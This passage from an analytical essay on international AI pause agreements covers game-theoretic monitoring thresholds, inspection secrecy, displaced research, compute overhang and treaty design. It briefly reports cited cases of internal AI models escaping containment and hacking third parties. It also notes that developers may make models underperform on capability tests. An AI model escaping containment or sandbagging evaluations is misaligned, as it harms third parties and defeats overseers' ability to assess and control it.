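where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. When *u* is about 4, the follower takes twice as long to catch up as it was behind. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the follower also needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

The *response window* is the time a state has to act on a rival's breach before it loses its position. Gan counts it from the start of the breach, so it includes the time the state takes to discover the breach. When the follower cheats, the window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. When the leader cheats, Gan assumes a window of 12 months.

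Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one of them advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and advancing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

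Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoners' dilemma. Each prefers a mutual pause to a race but does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring changes this by giving a cheat some chance of getting caught. Suppose monitoring produces *m* findings a month on average when someone is cheating, and the response window is *w* months. The chance of discovering the breach in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its programme and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if the average of these is no more than the 2.5 from compliance:

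1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w

In this example, deterrence requires only a 32 per cent chance of detection. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.0319, or one finding every 31 months on average. The CFC-11 breach of the Montreal Protocol took about six years to discover. Monitoring that took six years on average would find an AI breach within 12 months only about 15 per cent of the time, less than half the required chance.

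Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Neither will join if that is more than it gains from a mutual pause over a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs no more than this, and the two conditions together give

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months

The time before a secret programme catches up is long enough at the start of the pause, but it shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more hardware and catches up faster, even though the gap between the countries' models has not changed.

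| Month of the pause | Response window, months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement can no longer hold. By month 24 the window is down to 5.74 months. Deterring a breach would still be possible then, but it would leave each country worse off than the race, which is worth 1.0. A government that watched only its lead in capability would get no warning. The shrinking depends on growth in compute, so an agreement that also stopped both countries from adding chips would stop the decline Gan describes.

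### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions to see how long the agreement could last.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The response takes one month to start | 14.8 |
| The response takes two months to start | 10.9 |
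| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause carries about a third less risk of catastrophe if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises the payoff of a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The parties would have to verify the safety research too, but they would still be better off unless that raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

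When monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying at month 31.8 because too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up in secret before the scheduled restart. The agreement does not fail at that point.

Cooperation is possible for less time when the rivals are more equal. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it makes up its six-month lag in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research and doesn't slow down as it gets closer. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the original cost, though not at half that cost. If the rivals have equal capability as well, a cheat pulls ahead at once, and the time available depends on how large a secret lead has to be before it is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation is possible until month 12.4, but if six months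 is enough, it is never possible. This is discouraging for a treaty between the United States and China if the gap between them narrows.

None of these dates is a forecast. The capability figures come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control. The results are also very sensitive to the level of danger. In the scenario itself, a race that starts when the pause would have begun carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that level, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, the threat is believable from the beginning,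 but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months, it still reaches the most advanced level first, because its research is much faster. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower could use it militarily.

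Even when deterrence works in the model, a government might not feel safe. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the parties would need six times as much monitoring. That would cost each party about 5.2, while each gains only 1.5 from cooperating.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A country that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too, since a race is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. In the model, good monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't make the countries trust each other enough to choose it.

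Gan leaves out two problems that would make an agreement harder to keep. In the model, every finding is true, whereas real inspectors would often have ambiguous evidence, like the tremors that negotiators argued over in 1963. The cost of monitoring also stays constant. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right that smaller sites are much harder to find, each finding will become more expensive as algorithms improve, and the agreement could fail sooner than it would from compute growth alone.

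### Inspections that reveal too much

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the danger monitoring poses to the state being monitored. Monitoring has to show enough of a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would save money by not arming.

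Harack and colleagues give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to count nuclear weapons and also learn the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose the security services that protected him. An AI agreement could cause similar fears. Inspectors would want to check that every chip was where its owner had declared it, but an army that depended on those chips would not want a rival to have a list of their locations.

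Suppose we extend Gan's example beyond the original model by assuming that each country also loses 0.5 in secrets to inspections, however many findings they produce. The most that either country will pay for monitoring then falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 to 10.3 months. Cooperation ends just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

Civilian uses make the problem worse. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that states may want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. A single data centre might serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency, and inspectors looking for a forbidden training run could come across the secrets of all of them. According to Harack and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to collect information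 about the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets.

States accepted that convention anyway, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They did see secret violations of a chemical weapons ban as a serious threat, and spent decades working out how to verify a ban before they agreed to one. If governments believe that AI will determine which of them is stronger, they will probably insist on verification at least as thorough.

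Harack and colleagues say that the severity of the conflict between transparency and security depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information a check reveals, and how much rivals already know from spying. The naval treaties worked without intrusive inspections because states could see enough of one another's fleets. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by political changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible.

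### Can technology protect the secrets?

Harack and colleagues think that technology could remove much of this conflict for data centres. In their scheme, inspectors would not read a developer's code or data at all. The check would work as follows:

1. While a data centre runs a computation, its chips or network equipment produce a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it.
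2. The developer later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and secured together so that neither can read what is inside.
3. Computers there use the commitment to confirm that the developer has sent the real data.
4. A program checks the data against the rules of the agreement, and the other country learns only the result.

A rival would thus learn whether a training run had broken the cap, but not how the developer had trained the model. If this worked well, both sides could accept a much wider range of inspections than Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests.

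Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Data-centre verification can use security features that some leading chips already have, but MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. The alternative is to put new monitoring equipment into data-centre networks. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop it within months, but that the cost and difficulty of installing it widely are unknown.

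Both versions also require the two countries to inspect all the hardware in the relevant data centres and then monitor it continuously. This reveals less than reading the code would, but each country must still let its rival's inspectors into the building. The scheme can only check computations in data centres that inspectors know about, so it offers an answer to Coe and Vaynman for declared sites but does not help with the hidden chips that worry Koopmanschap and Barten.

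According to MIRI, inspectors could start using simpler methods almost immediately, if states let them in. They could count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras with existing technology. These methods also reveal the most, so governments that wanted a pause soon would have to accept more intrusion than governments that could wait for better equipment. If Gan's dates are even roughly right, governments could not begin a pause with intrusive inspections and count on the new technology to arrive before the agreement failed.

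Current laws rely largely on what developers report about themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says such reports do not replace outside checks. A reporting threshold without inspections would catch honest mistakes and create a record, but it would give a rival government little reason to believe nobody had left out a training run.

On 24 November 2026, American, Chinese and other researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how governments could turn broad aims into specific claims that the other side can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They are more cautious than Harack and colleagues about what is ready. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements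 both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

The joint authorship suggests that experts on both sides see verification as a problem they can discuss, but it does not show that either government would let the other's inspectors in. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. This work can start without a treaty, as it did for nuclear testing.

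## When is a leaky agreement worse than none?

Developers who get around a compute cap still get less for their money, because if the methods it leaves open gave better value, they would already be using them instead of large training runs. Supporters of partial limits add that even a short delay is useful. Critics reply that the displaced work may be more dangerous than the training it replaces, and that a cap may put the states that obey it at a disadvantage.

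### What a partial limit gains

By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a cap that held training compute constant would delay each year's worth of progress by about ten months, even as methods kept improving. If methods improved at the fastest rate in their range, the delay would be only about one month.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that researchers need time more than chips, energy or money to keep AI under control. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows the same reasoning in a scenario where the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would achieve this delay by slowing research, forcing AI laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

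Gan calculates how much a delay might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, using a powerful AI system adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds more with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two thirds. If two rivals race at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 per cent. Further delay then helps little, since a fourth year only lowers the probability from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent.

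These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced level makes both programmes safe, for example by building defences. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the probability after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, because the follower still has to pass through the dangerous stages. Gan also set the strength of safety research to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that careful regulation could cut the risk in a single country from 75 to about 40 per cent. The model therefore shows what follows if delay is valuable, but is not independent evidence that it is.

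A delay is also worth more at some times than at others. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last 3 months of an 18-month period. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* likewise argues that extra time is most useful shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when safety researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A cap that slowed AI years before that point would help much less. It would also postpone the good that AI could do, which would harm anyone who needed a new treatment in the meantime.

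### An example in which displaced effort does harm

In the two-channel example, a full ban on compute never left the rivals worse off in a pure race, as long as running the agreement cost nothing. It can if some kinds of effort endanger other people. Suppose each unit of a rival's compute harms a state by *d_c*, and each unit of the rival's unregulated effort harms it by *d_u*, in addition to any loss of position. Like the original example, this extension does not come from the trade literature, and its numbers are invented.

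Neither rival counts the harm it does to the other, so both choose the same effort as before. Under a cap of C, each still chooses unregulated effort of 1 − g·C, and its total loss is

loss = 1/2 + C²(1 − g²)/2 + d_c·C + d_u·(1 − g·C)

With no agreement, the loss is (1 + d_c + d_u)/(1 + g). With a full ban, it is 1/2 + d_u. Comparing the two, a ban makes matters worse when

g·d_u − d_c > (1 − g)/2

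For each unit of compute it removes, a ban prevents harm of d_c but adds g units of unregulated effort, which do harm of g·d_u. The left side is the net increase in harm, and the right side is what the rivals save by competing less, both per unit of compute removed. The table uses g = 0.5, at which each state would use 0.667 units of compute without an agreement.

| d_c | d_u | Loss with no agreement | Loss with a full ban | Loss with the best cap |
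|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 (a full ban) |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.985 (C = 0.2) |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.393 (C = 0.533) |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.73 (no cap) |

When the two kinds of effort are equally harmful, the ban is easily the best option. When unregulated effort is ten times as harmful, the ban is worse than no agreement, and the best cap cuts compute by only a fifth. That cap saves each state 0.007, which the cost of a single inspection team might cancel. In the last row, any cap low enough to change behaviour makes things worse.

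The answer also depends on how easily effort moves. With d_c at 0.1 and g at 0.9, a ban makes matters worse if d_u exceeds 0.17, so unregulated effort has to be only slightly more dangerous than compute. With g at 0.1, d_u would have to exceed 5.5. If g is zero or negative, a ban can't make matters worse in this example, however dangerous unregulated effort is, because the ban doesn't increase that effort.

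### Is less visible AI work more dangerous?

A leaky agreement could be worse than none if it pushes AI development into more dangerous forms or less careful hands. A government that exempts national security from a cap might move its most ambitious projects into military laboratories, where fewer outsiders can object to a reckless experiment. Developers who relocate to avoid rules may be the ones who care least about safety. A cap on compute could also encourage research into better algorithms, which are easier to copy than a data centre, so the danger from them can spread to people who have no part in the competition. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. The research encouraged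 by a cap would bring that point closer.

Nobody has measured how dangerous hidden AI work is compared with visible work. A well-known warning from another field is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued in secret after the Soviet Union joined the convention banning such weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. Secrecy stopped outsiders from learning from the accident, though it may not have caused it, since open laboratories have accidents too.

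Nuclear testing, by contrast, became much safer for the public when the 1963 treaty pushed tests underground, though the tests also became much harder to observe. Underground tests released far less fallout, so by that measure d_u was far lower than d_c.

For AI, the closest evidence comes from work inside the leading companies. The Center for American Progress refers to recent cases of internal AI models escaping containment and hacking third parties. So a model can do harm before it is released, and a cap that led developers to keep more of their work internal would not remove that danger. But outsiders were already watching these companies closely, so the cases don't show how much worse a secret laboratory would be.

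Work that moves abroad doesn't always escape regulation either. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has spent four years building mandatory registration and testing for AI models without dramatically slowing innovation. Those rules would probably do little to restrain a secret state project, but they would apply to many commercial ones.

Much of the effort displaced by a cap would probably stay in the same companies, with the same staff working on post-training or better data. That work seems unlikely to be ten times as dangerous as a large training run. Hidden military projects might be that dangerous, so the danger depends largely on how much of the displaced work goes to them.

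### How easily would effort move?

The earlier evidence suggested that *g* is probably positive for a cap on single training runs, and lower for an agreement that also limits chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop each of a set of past algorithmic innovations, and counts how many would have been possible under various caps. The paper concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that the chips rival states already have are probably enough for current kinds of innovation.

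This is some evidence against a strongly negative *g*, because it suggests that researchers could keep working under a cap. It is weaker evidence on whether a cap would make them do more. A simple count also weights every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gains they measured.

AI Impacts doubts that developers would put much more effort into algorithms if they couldn't increase training compute. Staff who build huge training systems may not be good at inventing new methods. Laboratories also aren't short of money for research, so they would presumably be making faster algorithmic progress already if they easily could. This is a guess about how laboratories work, and the chips that a cap on large runs would free for experiments may be more valuable than AI Impacts thinks. But if the guess is right, *g*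 is close to zero for algorithmic research, and a cap would do little to increase the danger from it.

A cap on large training runs could do more harm than good, but only if effort moves easily and much of it goes somewhere far more dangerous. There is moderate evidence that effort can move, but very little that most of it would go to such places.

### Would progress jump when a cap ends?

The example leaves out what happens when an agreement ends. By then developers may have many more chips and better algorithms than when it began, and they could use them all at once. People who study AI policy call this unused potential an *overhang*.

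Suppose a cap on training runs lasts three years, and compute keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes. Developers would then have 64 times as much compute. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years. When the cap ended, a developer could suddenly use 64 × 27, or about 1,700 times, as much effective compute as before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), continued exponential growth in compute and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030, and algorithms have historically become 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. Without a cap, developers might have reached the same level over three years. The fear is that after a cap they would do so in a few months, with little time to test each new system or for society to adapt.

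AI Impacts argues that such a jump can happen only if a cap ends suddenly or fails through evasion, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. They probably couldn't catch up completely. A laboratory learns from each training run how to do the next, so its 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors and skilled staff, which speed up further progress, and a cap would reduce all three. AI Impacts expects developers to catch up partially but doesn't claim to know how far.

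In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents and found none, though he allowed for partial exceptions in a later discussion of the piece. Land speed records jumped somewhat after a break, but the burst didn't last and few people put much effort into them. Something similar may have happened to the US Navy between the world wars, although not to the other great powers' navies. The cause there seems to have been different, because a navy can grow quickly just by taking a larger share of national income.

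A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be unusual. In most technologies, progress depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates while that research is paused. In AI the main obstacle may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. This serious objection makes the lack of precedents much less reassuring. The overhang would be smaller under an agreement that also stopped the parties from adding chips.

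Gan's estimates already include some of this effect. In the model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so research restarts at a faster pace, and a 12-month pause still cuts the risk by about two thirds. But the model measures the danger of training by how much capability developers gain, regardless of how quickly they gain it. A faster climb is worse in the model only because it leaves fewer months for safety research. People who worry about a jump reject that assumption.

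In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause. One critic agreed that removing all limits after a temporary pause would make a sudden leap more likely, but said that nobody was proposing this, because a pause was supposed to lead to lasting international rules. Belrose answered that nobody could assume it would, and asked whether a pause that never led to such rules would be worse than none. In Gan's main example, cooperation breaks down after 19 months of a planned 36, and a real agreement could end just as suddenly, whatever its supporters intended.

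Belrose also opposes an effective pause. She put the chance that an effective global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 per cent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from failing to align AI with human aims at only 1 to 2 per cent. Someone who reversed those figures would support such a pause by the same reasoning.

AI Impacts recommends a cap that rises gradually over one that expires. The AI Futures Project would go further and make the build-up of chips reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity its rival had added since signing, for instance with built-in kill switches. That would remove most of the overhang in chips, but both sides would keep their better algorithms.

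### Would the side that complies fall behind?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that any treaty would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its people did not obey. They believe China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They cite as precedents Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other parties knew about and did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

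They also think that verification can't work, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no difference an inspector could see. (According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this point, and the authors edited it.) They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

In the two-channel example, with the harms left out and *g* kept at 0.5, each state loses 0.5 if both honour a full ban. If one secretly uses as much compute as it would have without an agreement, the honest state loses 0.833, compared with 0.667 in an open race. An honest state therefore gains from the ban on average only if the probability of such cheating is below one half, and the same threshold holds for any *g* below 1. If falling far behind would be a disaster, the probability would have to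 be much lower for the ban to be worthwhile.

Dodge and Hochberg's example of the legal brief is a good objection to rules on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training, because inspectors would be looking for large numbers of chips running for weeks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that digital monitoring combined with on-site inspectors would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and expects that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That is plausible as long as the declared projects keep advancing, but if the honest states stopped completely, even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them.

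Whether a rival would want to cheat depends partly on what it believes about AI. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025), countries tend to speed up when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste. If they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dodge and Hochberg treat China as seeing mainly the advantage. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects this view. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed down one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries.

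Others question how much the complying side would lose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter. This may be true of testing and reporting duties, but a strict compute cap would set a leading developer back far more. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that a country becomes more secure by dropping its safeguards to stay ahead. Neither argument is useful to a state that has stopped its largest training runs while its rival has not. In Gan's model, some purely domestic limits even raise global risk when a rival keeps racing.

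The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning that a state can sign a ban and break it on a huge scale for years. It is harder to name any lasting advantage the Soviet Union gained over the countries that complied. A secret lead in AI might be much more useful, so the quality of verification matters more for AI agreements than it did for the biological weapons ban.

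Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and expertise without any agreement, and to develop AI as fast as possible. That policy leaks too, and they cite chip smuggling through Singapore and Chinese customers using restricted chips over the cloud as evidence that nobody enforces the current controls rigorously. To stop these leaks, the American government would have to find out where advanced chips are and who is using them, which is most of what inspectors would need to know under a compute treaty.

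## How can an agreement be written so that less escapes it?

Limiting more things leaves competition fewer places to move, but negotiators have to define, argue over and later check every term they add. The WTO agreement took about eight years to negotiate and fills some 24,000 pages, yet it is still highly incomplete. Governments in the world trading system have spent more than 50 years trying to limit subsidies without agreeing on a concise definition of a subsidy. Both examples come from *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2006), a paper on which gaps negotiators should leave on purpose.

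### Why negotiators leave gaps

In the model by Horn and colleagues, governments can use tariffs, consumption taxes and subsidies. They sometimes have good reasons to do so, for example to discourage a product that causes local pollution, but nobody knows during the negotiations how bad the pollution will be. The cost of the agreement depends on how much it covers:

cost = (cost per policy × policies limited) + (cost per contingency × contingencies named)

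A contingency is a circumstance, such as a surge in imports, that changes a limit. The best agreement leaves the governments with the largest joint benefit after costs, including those of lawyers, delays and later checks.

If adding terms to an agreement took no effort, governments would limit every policy and adjust each limit to circumstances. As terms take more effort, governments leave some policies unrestricted or set fixed limits. If terms take too much effort, governments do better with no agreement.

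A government that is free to set a policy can respond to events the negotiators did not foresee, but it can also use that policy to win back trade protection it has given up. Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, lists three conditions under which subsidies are best left unregulated: the country has little power over world prices, it trades little, or subsidies are a poor substitute for tariffs. These conditions could explain why governments regulated subsidies more strictly as trade grew, and why they exempted developing countries from many of the rules.

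By the same reasoning, a compute agreement could leave a country with very few chips largely alone, because that country could do little with a loophole. It could also leave longer reasoning in mass-market services unrestricted, since that is a poor substitute for training. But as AI becomes more valuable, states gain more from every loophole, so one that was harmless when they signed may later be worth closing.

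In the earlier compute example, the choice depends on *g*, which measures how well unregulated effort replaces compute. Without an agreement, each state's cost is 1/(1 + g). A full ban on compute lowers it to 0.50, and also banning unregulated effort would lower it to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing and checking the compute ban costs each state 0.10. The table shows what each state gains after these costs.

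| g | Ban on compute only | Ban on both, if the second ban costs 0.60 | Ban on both, if the second ban costs 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.13 |

If the second ban costs 0.60, the states should ban only compute at g = 0.5 and sign nothing at g = 0.9. If it costs 0.30, they should ban both compute and unregulated effort in every row. At g = 0.9, a compute ban is worthwhile only as part of the broader agreement. Horn and colleagues similarly find that an added term can bring at least as much gain as the one before it. When two taxes are perfect substitutes, for example, limiting one achieves nothing unless the agreement also limits the other.

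The example treats all unregulated effort as wasted rivalry, so it overstates the benefit of banning that effort. Still, it suggests that research into cheaper verification could make a treaty worth signing when it otherwise would not be.

### Promising a result

Governments can also promise a result instead of listing every substitute. Exporters care about a lower tariff because it lets them sell more. *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2001) therefore treats a tariff agreement as a promise of *market access*, meaning the amount a country will import at a given world price.

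WTO rules protect this promise through the *non-violation complaint*. Suppose a country cuts its shoe tariff and then introduces slow inspections that keep foreign shoes out. Its partner can complain even if the inspections break no rule. If the complaint succeeds, the country has to offer compensation, usually by restoring the access in some other way. Otherwise, the partner may withdraw a concession of equal value.

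In Bagwell and Staiger's model, governments acting alone allow too little market access, but they choose a sensible mix of tariffs and domestic rules for the access they do allow. An agreement therefore needs to secure only the amount of access. A government may tighten a product standard if it lowers the tariff enough to make up for the lost access. Present rules do not let it raise a tariff above its ceiling after relaxing a standard. Bagwell and Staiger show that if this were allowed, governments could reach an efficient outcome by negotiating over tariffs alone.

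Governments have rarely brought these complaints. Between 1947 and 1995, only 14 of more than 250 proceedings centred on them, perhaps because the trade effects of a domestic rule are hard to prove. The threat of a complaint may still have deterred some governments.

In an AI agreement, the promised result would be a limit on capability. The parties could promise not to exceed what 10²⁵ FLOP achieves with the methods known when they sign. If one party's developers then found methods six times as efficient, that party would have to lower its own cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to use them. A rival could complain about a model that was too capable even if every training run had stayed under the cap.

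This would cover algorithms, data and distillation without naming them, but it would be much harder to apply than the trade rule because a state can keep its best model secret. The trade rule also covers only changes that the partner did not anticipate. Everyone expects algorithms to improve, so an AI agreement would have to explicitly cover foreseeable improvements.

The usual trade remedy would also be dangerous, because a party that responded to a breach by training a larger model of its own would increase the risk to everyone. It would be better to make the offender give up compute or stop using the model it trained in breach.

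Bagwell and Staiger also assume that countries affect one another only through markets. But AI can harm other countries directly, and a model in a careless laboratory is more dangerous than an equally capable one in a secure laboratory. A promise about capability would therefore have to supplement rules on how developers work.

### Designation by capability

The EU AI Act already combines a compute threshold with a judgement about capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to meet this test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

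Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider criteria including the model's size, training data, compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a large impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

Designation covers models that a compute threshold misses because they become highly capable with little compute, whether through distillation, better data or a method not yet invented. The drawback is that a developer planning a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP cannot be sure which duties will apply.

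The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in how testers word their questions can noticeably change a model's results, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. Answering biology questions, for example, is different from helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would rather start with evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and design practical tests from there.

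A developer may also have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would require the developer to provide evidence that its model is safe. A lack of evidence would then count against the developer, but someone would still have to judge the evidence it provides.

The Commission can demand information about models on the European market, but no international body could do the same for a model whose existence a government denied. Designation also normally comes after training, when someone could already steal the model. Designation is therefore better suited to triggering safety duties than to replacing a cap. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical body could instead test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether the limits were still low enough.

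### Thresholds that a technical body can lower

As methods improve, a cap loosens until the parties revise it. At the rates used earlier, a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a cap reviewed every two months loosens by 20 to 35 per cent between reviews, and one reviewed every three years by a factor of 27 to 216. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil want the parties to meet at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest that revisions may be needed every couple of months.

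Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must register, and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting posed a security risk. A change made this way would last 30 days, after which it would need the approval of an executive council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other members could recommend amendments to the agreement but not vote on them.

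This procedure is fast enough for a sudden discovery, but the 30-day limit makes it weak against steady progress. The state with the better algorithms would gain most from a high cap and could block every permanent cut. The veto prevents a rival from using technical revisions to cripple a party's AI industry, but it also lets either of the two main competitors stop the cap from being lowered as algorithms improve.

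The parties could reverse the default by agreeing that the cap falls by a factor of 3 each year unless the council votes to stop it. That would require no measurement, but the schedule could be badly wrong. After three years, the cap would be 8 times too loose if efficiency had risen by a factor of 6 a year, and 8 times too tight if it had risen by a factor of only 1.5 a year.

A fixed schedule for lowering the compute cap, with regular review, seems more workable than a formula tied to measured efficiency. The formula would adapt better in principle, but published estimates of efficiency gains range from a factor of less than 2 to about 60 a year, so the parties would argue about the measurement. With a fixed schedule, though, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller training runs as the cap fell.

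### Counting across runs and limiting methods

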